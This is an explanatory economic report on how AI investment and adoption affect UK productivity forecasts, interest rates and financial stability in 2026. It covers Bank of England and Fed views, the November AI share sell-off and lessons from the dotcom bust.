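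But the comparison with Greenspan depends on timing. In the mid-1990s few people had noticed the productivity gains, so few had spent money because they expected more. In 2026 businesses and investors already assume AI will bring large gains. Austan Goolsbee, the president of the Chicago Fed, has argued that an expected productivity boom can therefore call for higher rates. A family that expects to be richer in five years may buy a bigger house now, before the economy can produce any more. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates* explains that this extra borrowing and spending tends to raise interest rates, though people who fear for their jobs may spend less.

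Faster productivity growth can also raise the neutral interest rate, the rate that neither speeds up the economy nor slows it down. Axios' *How AI complicates things for the Fed* (2026) explains that firms want to invest more when they expect better returns, which pushes up the cost of borrowing. In the simplest textbook models, a permanent increase of one percentage point in growth raises the neutral rate by about one point. In a February speech published by the Federal Reserve (2026), Cook suggested that AI investment might already have raised the neutral rate in the US. She added that the effect could reverse once productivity gains are more fully realised. A one-off rise in the level of productivity would therefore be more likely to bring lower rates than a lasting increase in growth would, and Bailey hopes for the lasting increase.

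Events since Warsh took over have favoured Kohn's side of the argument. In September the Fed voted unanimously to raise its rate by a quarter of a point, and Warsh cited a strong economy, above-target inflation and tension in the Middle East. In October he said that AI would eventually create wealth but that the path might be "very bumpy", and he promised to contain inflation, according to ABC News' *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh warns of AI 'shock' for economy* (2026). This does not refute his earlier case, since the productivity gains may simply be late, but it suggests that he was not willing to set policy as though they had arrived.

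Kohn's argument applies less to the UK than to the US. The UK has some spare capacity, so an AI project is less likely to take workers from other employers. It also buys much of its AI from abroad. A Leeds law firm that subscribes to an American model could raise its output, while most of the building work, and the competition for electricians, happens in places like Texas. In principle, AI could therefore raise supply in the UK while adding less to demand than it does in the US.

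The UK cannot avoid that strain completely, because it pays more for imported electronics and borrows in the same global markets as the companies building data centres. Klaas Knot, the former Dutch central banker, reportedly said in October that much of the rise in Europe's long-term interest rates had spilled over from elsewhere because AI financing is global. Long-term borrowing costs have risen in the UK too, although the Bank attributes this to geopolitical uncertainty and worries about government debt. AI investment in other countries could therefore make British mortgages more expensive even if no data centres open in the UK.

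But AI may hold down wages. Kohn said people worried about what AI would do to their jobs had not asked for higher pay, and Knot gave the same worry as one reason for modest pay growth in Europe. If British workers behave similarly, AI could reduce inflation before it makes anyone more productive. The UK shows little sign of this so far. Firms in the Decision Maker Panel reported pay growth of 3.9% in the three months to October and expected 3.4% a year later, and the Bank of England still thinks pay is growing slightly too fast to be consistent with 2% inflation.

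Kohn's ordering fits the UK in 2026, when AI raised demand more than supply, but the effect on interest rates was probably small. Warsh's earlier argument could become more relevant towards the end of the decade if firms get the gains they expect.

### Other forecasts of UK productivity

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the independent body that makes forecasts for the government's budgets, has been less optimistic than the Bank about productivity. In November 2025, it forecast that trend productivity growth would rise slowly to 1.0% in 2030, according to Moore's *OBR Cuts UK GDP And Productivity Growth Forecast*.

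| Annual growth | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OBR, trend productivity (November 2025) | 0.7% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Bank, trend productivity (November 2026) | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | No forecast |
| Bank, expected output per worker (November 2026) | 0.4% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 0.8% | No forecast |

Over 2027 to 2029, the Bank's trend growth adds up to about half a percentage point more than the OBR's. In a £3,000bn economy, that is £15bn a year by 2029. The gap is not good evidence that the Bank expects more from AI, because the OBR made these forecasts before the ONS revised its history of output per hour. The OBR has also since published a new forecast with the October 2026 Budget.

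The Bank's two rows also differ, partly because a trend is the rate it expects once temporary influences have passed, while the last row is its forecast for each year. Output per worker also grows more slowly than output per hour when people work shorter hours, as the Bank expects them to. The weak figure for 2026 relies on the household survey, whereas Bank staff used other measures to estimate growth of 1.5% a year.

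The OECD was gloomier than the Bank about the next two years. Earlier in 2026 it expected UK growth of 0.9% that year and 1.1% in 2027, with unemployment averaging 5.5% in 2026. It also expected the Bank to cut interest rates further. These are short-term forecasts for the whole economy, made when the energy shock was the main concern, so they are weak evidence of how much AI might add later. The OECD's figure for 2027 is close to the Bank's 1.3%, but forecasters with very different views about AI can arrive at similar growth figures.

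The firms in the Decision Maker Panel are far more hopeful. If the whole economy gained the 0.9 percentage points a year they expect from AI, on top of the Bank's 1% trend, potential supply would grow by about 2.3% a year instead of 1.4%. By the end of 2029, the economy could then produce about 2.7% more than the Bank assumes, worth roughly £80bn a year.

Firms expect only about half of the extra £80bn to come as higher output. On those figures, GDP would be about £40bn higher by the end of 2029, and the other £40bn would be work that people could do but nobody was paying them for. Spare capacity would more than double, from 1.1% to about 2.5%. Under Taylor's rule, the interest rate would then be about 0.7 points lower, unless the neutral rate had risen. The Bank would have a reason to cut rates to help people find other work, almost the reverse of its position in November.

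The full 0.9 points is an optimistic case, but even a third of it would raise trend productivity growth from 1% to 1.3%. By the end of 2029, the economy could then produce nearly 1% more than the Bank assumes. That gain would be about the same size as the growth surprise of 2026, but it would come from better ways of working and would not fade when a construction project ended.

Bailey's hopes could therefore start to come true in 2028 or 2029, within the forecast period, and the Bank allows for that. He gave no date in Zurich, and his comparison with electricity suggests he may have expected a longer wait. The MPC plans to review its 1% assumption for trend productivity using new industry figures that the ONS is due to publish in February 2027. If it raised that assumption and gave AI as the reason, the Bank's forecast would include part of what Bailey described as a hope.

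## Could a fall in AI share prices undo the benefit?

A large fall in AI share prices could undo much of the benefit from AI spending within a year or two. It would be less likely to undo what firms have gained by using AI, because their staff would keep the skills and most of the tools would still work. Since the UK does little data-centre building of its own, the bigger danger probably comes from households spending less or lenders cutting credit.

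### How Bailey thought the boom could disappoint

EconoTimes reported that Bailey, speaking in Zurich, described four ways the AI boom could go wrong for investors. One is that they have overestimated the returns. AI could be very useful and still disappoint them, because a company that saves its customers £1bn may collect only a small part of that in fees.

Returns could also be as good as investors hope but arrive late, as happened with electricity. According to Alencar, Bailey thought the world probably moves faster now, but not necessarily as fast as markets expect. Delay alone can cut a share price sharply. Suppose investors expect £200 in five years and want a return of 10% a year. They will pay £124 today. If they learn that the same £200 will take ten years to arrive, they will pay only £77, which is 38% less.

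Bailey's third worry was that investors value competing companies as though all of them will succeed. If investors value each of five companies as though it will win 40% of the same market, they are assuming a market twice its real size. Bailey had made the same point in a BBC interview on 1 October, when he said that Netscape led internet search before Google and no longer exists (Dina, 2026, *‘Not everybody always wins’*). Netscape was known for its web browser rather than for search, but it still illustrates his point, because people kept browsing the web after the company failed.

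Finally, the public could lose trust in AI. Bailey said this could hurt asset values until businesses and the authorities dealt with the cause.

Bailey called bubble spotting "an imprecise science" and did not say that a bubble had formed. His deputy for financial stability, Sarah Breeden, was blunter. City AM's *Andrew Bailey warns on AI* quotes her as saying that she expected "an adjustment at some point".

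These warnings are consistent with Bailey's claim about growth. A share price depends on profits a company may earn many years from now, while GDP measures work people have already done. If a British consultancy installed an AI system in August, its work added to third-quarter output whatever happened to Nvidia's shares in November. For the same reason, the growth Bailey described does not show that AI shares are worth their price.

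The effect on the UK, which buys much of its AI from abroad, would depend largely on why share prices fell. If competition destroyed AI companies' profits, a law firm in Leeds might get the same tools for less, but it might stop using them if the public lost trust in AI.

### The November sell-off

Share prices had already fallen sharply when Bailey spoke. On 5 November the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell by 4.4%, its worst day since April 2025. The Nasdaq, which contains more technology companies, fell by 5.5%. Alencar put the day's loss in US share values at more than £2.4 trillion. Little Apple Post's *A brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) described months of worry that expensive borrowing would slow the building of data centres. Democratic victories in the US midterm elections on 3 November had raised a further concern that governments might force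 pauses in construction.

Prices soon rebounded, and by 11 November the S&P 500 was within 2.6% of its record, according to The Daily News' *AI stocks lead Wall Street rebound* (2026). A second, apparently deeper fall followed, and AI shares were still volatile on 25 November, when the market recovered most of a steep early loss, according to ABC News' *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 11/25/2026* (2026).

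At its lowest, the S&P 500 was more than 11% below its October record. By 1 December it had regained about half of that loss and was 5.3% below the record, according to The Korea Times' *Nvidia, other AI stocks rise and help Wall Street recover* (2026). Nvidia was still about 34% below its peak. Because Nvidia is one of the largest companies in the index, the other companies had fallen by less than 5.3% on average. Investors had lost much more confidence in the leading AI chip company than in American business in general.

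It is too early to know whether the sell-off affected UK output. Official GDP figures for the fourth quarter will not appear until early 2027.

### What the Financial Policy Committee found

The FPC was more concerned about debt than about share prices. According to Dina, its September record put AI-related debt issued worldwide in 2026 at about $450bn by early September, more than double the total for all of 2025. When a company fails, its shareholders bear their own losses. If it has borrowed heavily, its lenders lose money too, and may then lend less to companies that have nothing to do with AI.

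At the end of September the FPC warned that technology was increasing risks to the financial system and linking them more closely (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). In early November it again thought linked shocks had become more likely, and it kept a capital buffer for banks at 2%, according to Financial News' *What did the Bank of England say about UK financial stability risks?* (2026). Banks build up this extra capital in normal times, in proportion to the riskiness of their assets. In a crisis the FPC can reduce the requirement so that banks can absorb losses and keep lending.

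The newest assessment is the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, after most of the sell-off. The FPC found that AI investment had supported global growth, but that its financing was growing very quickly and was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". In a circular deal, a chipmaker might invest in an AI company that uses the money to buy its chips. Both companies look healthy while the deals continue, but if one gets into trouble, the other loses a customer or supplier as well as an investment.

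The report also estimated that hyperscalers, the largest cloud and AI companies, would issue more than $305bn of AI-related bonds in 2026. That is about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The $305bn figure covers the full year but is lower than the $450bn because it leaves out other borrowers, such as chipmakers and data-centre operators.

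The committee's concern has grown over the past year. In December 2025, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) warned that deeper links between AI companies and credit markets could turn a fall in asset prices into losses on loans. In July 2026, the FPC added that leverage (investing with borrowed money) had risen significantly in equity markets, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publishes latest Financial Stability Report* (2026). Investors who have borrowed to buy shares may have to sell when prices fall, which pushes prices down further.

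In late November the FPC reported that the UK financial system had been resilient and that trouble had spread little between markets. That is reassuring, but the fall in share prices was not severe. The US market fell by about a tenth and recovered half of the loss within weeks.

### How a fall would reach the UK

A fall in share prices makes it harder for AI companies to raise money. They get less for any new shares they sell, and lenders may demand higher interest. Suppose a developer borrows £700m for a data centre that should earn £50m a year before interest. At 6% the interest is £42m a year and the project makes a profit, but at 8% it is £56m and the developer would be better off not building.

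Cancelling data centres would do little direct damage to UK GDP. Total investment in digital infrastructure, including telecoms, was £11.2bn in 2025. If it halved, and if 70% of the lost spending would have gone on imports, output would fall by about £1.7bn, or less than 0.1%. Developers would probably finish most half-built sites, so the fall would be gradual.

Lost orders for business services could matter more. The Bank's estimate implies that new AI-related activity added roughly 0.4%, or about £12bn a year, to GDP in 2026. Losing all of this work over the following year would subtract 0.4 percentage points from growth, which the Bank expects to be only 1.3% in 2027. A total loss is unlikely. A retailer halfway through installing an AI system has little reason to stop because American shares have fallen, but a start-up that pays its programmers with investors' money may have to.

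The largest effect could come from households, many of which hold US technology shares through pensions and index funds. The Bank expects British households to cut their saving by a little over 2% of income during 2026, but people who see their savings shrink may spend less. If households reversed half of that cut in saving, their spending would fall by about 1%. Household spending makes up about 60% of the economy, so GDP could fall by up to 0.6% before allowing for lower imports.

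| Route to the UK | UK figures available | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Dearer finance | Bank Rate is 4% | How many AI projects would no longer be worthwhile |
| Cancelled data centres | £11.2bn invested in digital infrastructure in 2025 | How much of it was for AI |
| Lost orders for services | New AI-related activity worth about 0.4% of GDP | How much relies on investors' money |
| Lower household wealth | Household spending is about 60% of GDP | How much people would lose and how they would react |
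| Losses for lenders | Banks' 2% capital buffer | How much UK banks and funds have lent to AI companies |

The UK figures indicate roughly how large most of these effects could be, but not how strongly each would respond to a fall in share prices. The missing information on lenders is the most worrying, because credit losses can spread well beyond AI. The effects could also reinforce one another. For example, a consultancy that loses orders may lay off staff, who then spend less.

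A slump in AI investment would help the economy in some ways. The Bank of England thinks that AI companies' demand for capital may be pushing up interest rates around the world, so a slump could make other borrowing cheaper. It would also reduce demand for memory chips, which have been pushing up the price of imported electronics.

### What would be lost and what would remain

If companies stop building AI data centres, the economy loses a source of demand within months, but the existing buildings, power connections and cables can last for decades. If the owner goes bankrupt, a new one can buy the site cheaply and charge less for computing power. AI chips provide less lasting benefit because they may be out of date in about five years.

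Skills and new ways of working would probably survive too. A law firm that has learned to check contracts with AI would still know how to do it after share prices fell. UK firms estimate that AI has raised their productivity by about 0.5%. If that applied to the whole economy, it would be worth about £15bn a year, slightly more than the AI-related activity at risk. Both figures are rough, so it is safer to treat the two benefits as similar in size.

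But a firm that uses AI might have to pay more for it. If AI companies have been using investors' money to keep prices low or give tools away, they would find it harder to keep doing so. Firms that rely on free tools would be the most exposed.

The dotcom bust offers a useful comparison. The Nasdaq fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002 as investors lost faith in internet companies. Official US figures, rounded to the nearest whole percentage point, show very different paths for investment and productivity:

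| US annual growth | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 4% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| Business investment | 9% | −2% | −7% | 2% |
| Output per hour in business | 3% | 3% | 4% | 4% |

Business investment fell by about 9% over two years, and the US had a short recession in 2001. Yet output per hour grew faster than before. Firms were still learning to use the computers and software they had bought in the 1990s. They could also use the fibre-optic cables that telecoms companies had laid during the boom, most of which carried little traffic at first.

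Technology contributed to the fast productivity growth, but so did staff cuts after the boom, and growth slowed around the middle of the decade. Even so, the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that a crash in technology shares undoes the gains from using the technology.

The UK came through the bust better than the US did. The FTSE 100, the main index of large UK companies, lost more than half its value between the end of 1999 and March 2003, but the economy grew by around 2% in both 2001 and 2002. Output per hour also kept growing by about 2% a year until the financial crisis.

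A crash in 2027 could be worse if it spread through debt. Raghuram Rajan, a former IMF chief economist who warned of the 2008 crisis, told Fuster and Steck (2025), in *The current development is reminiscent of the dot-com bubble*, that the AI boom reminded him of both the dotcom bubble and the 2008 crisis. Companies borrowed heavily during the dotcom boom too, particularly in telecoms, but bank losses did not bring down the wider financial system as they did in 2008. The $450bn of AI debt is a reason to worry that an AI bust might spread further, though nothing in the November report suggests that UK banks are in the position they were in before 2008.

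Central banks would also find it harder to help. The Bank of England cut its interest rate from 6% to 4% during 2001, when inflation was low. In November 2026 it had just raised Bank Rate to 4% and expected inflation to reach almost 5%. In the US, traders put the chance of another Federal Reserve rate rise in December at nearly 90%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). A severe crash would lower inflation and make cuts easier to justify, but with energy prices still pushing inflation up, the Bank might have to wait longer to cut rates than it did in 2001.
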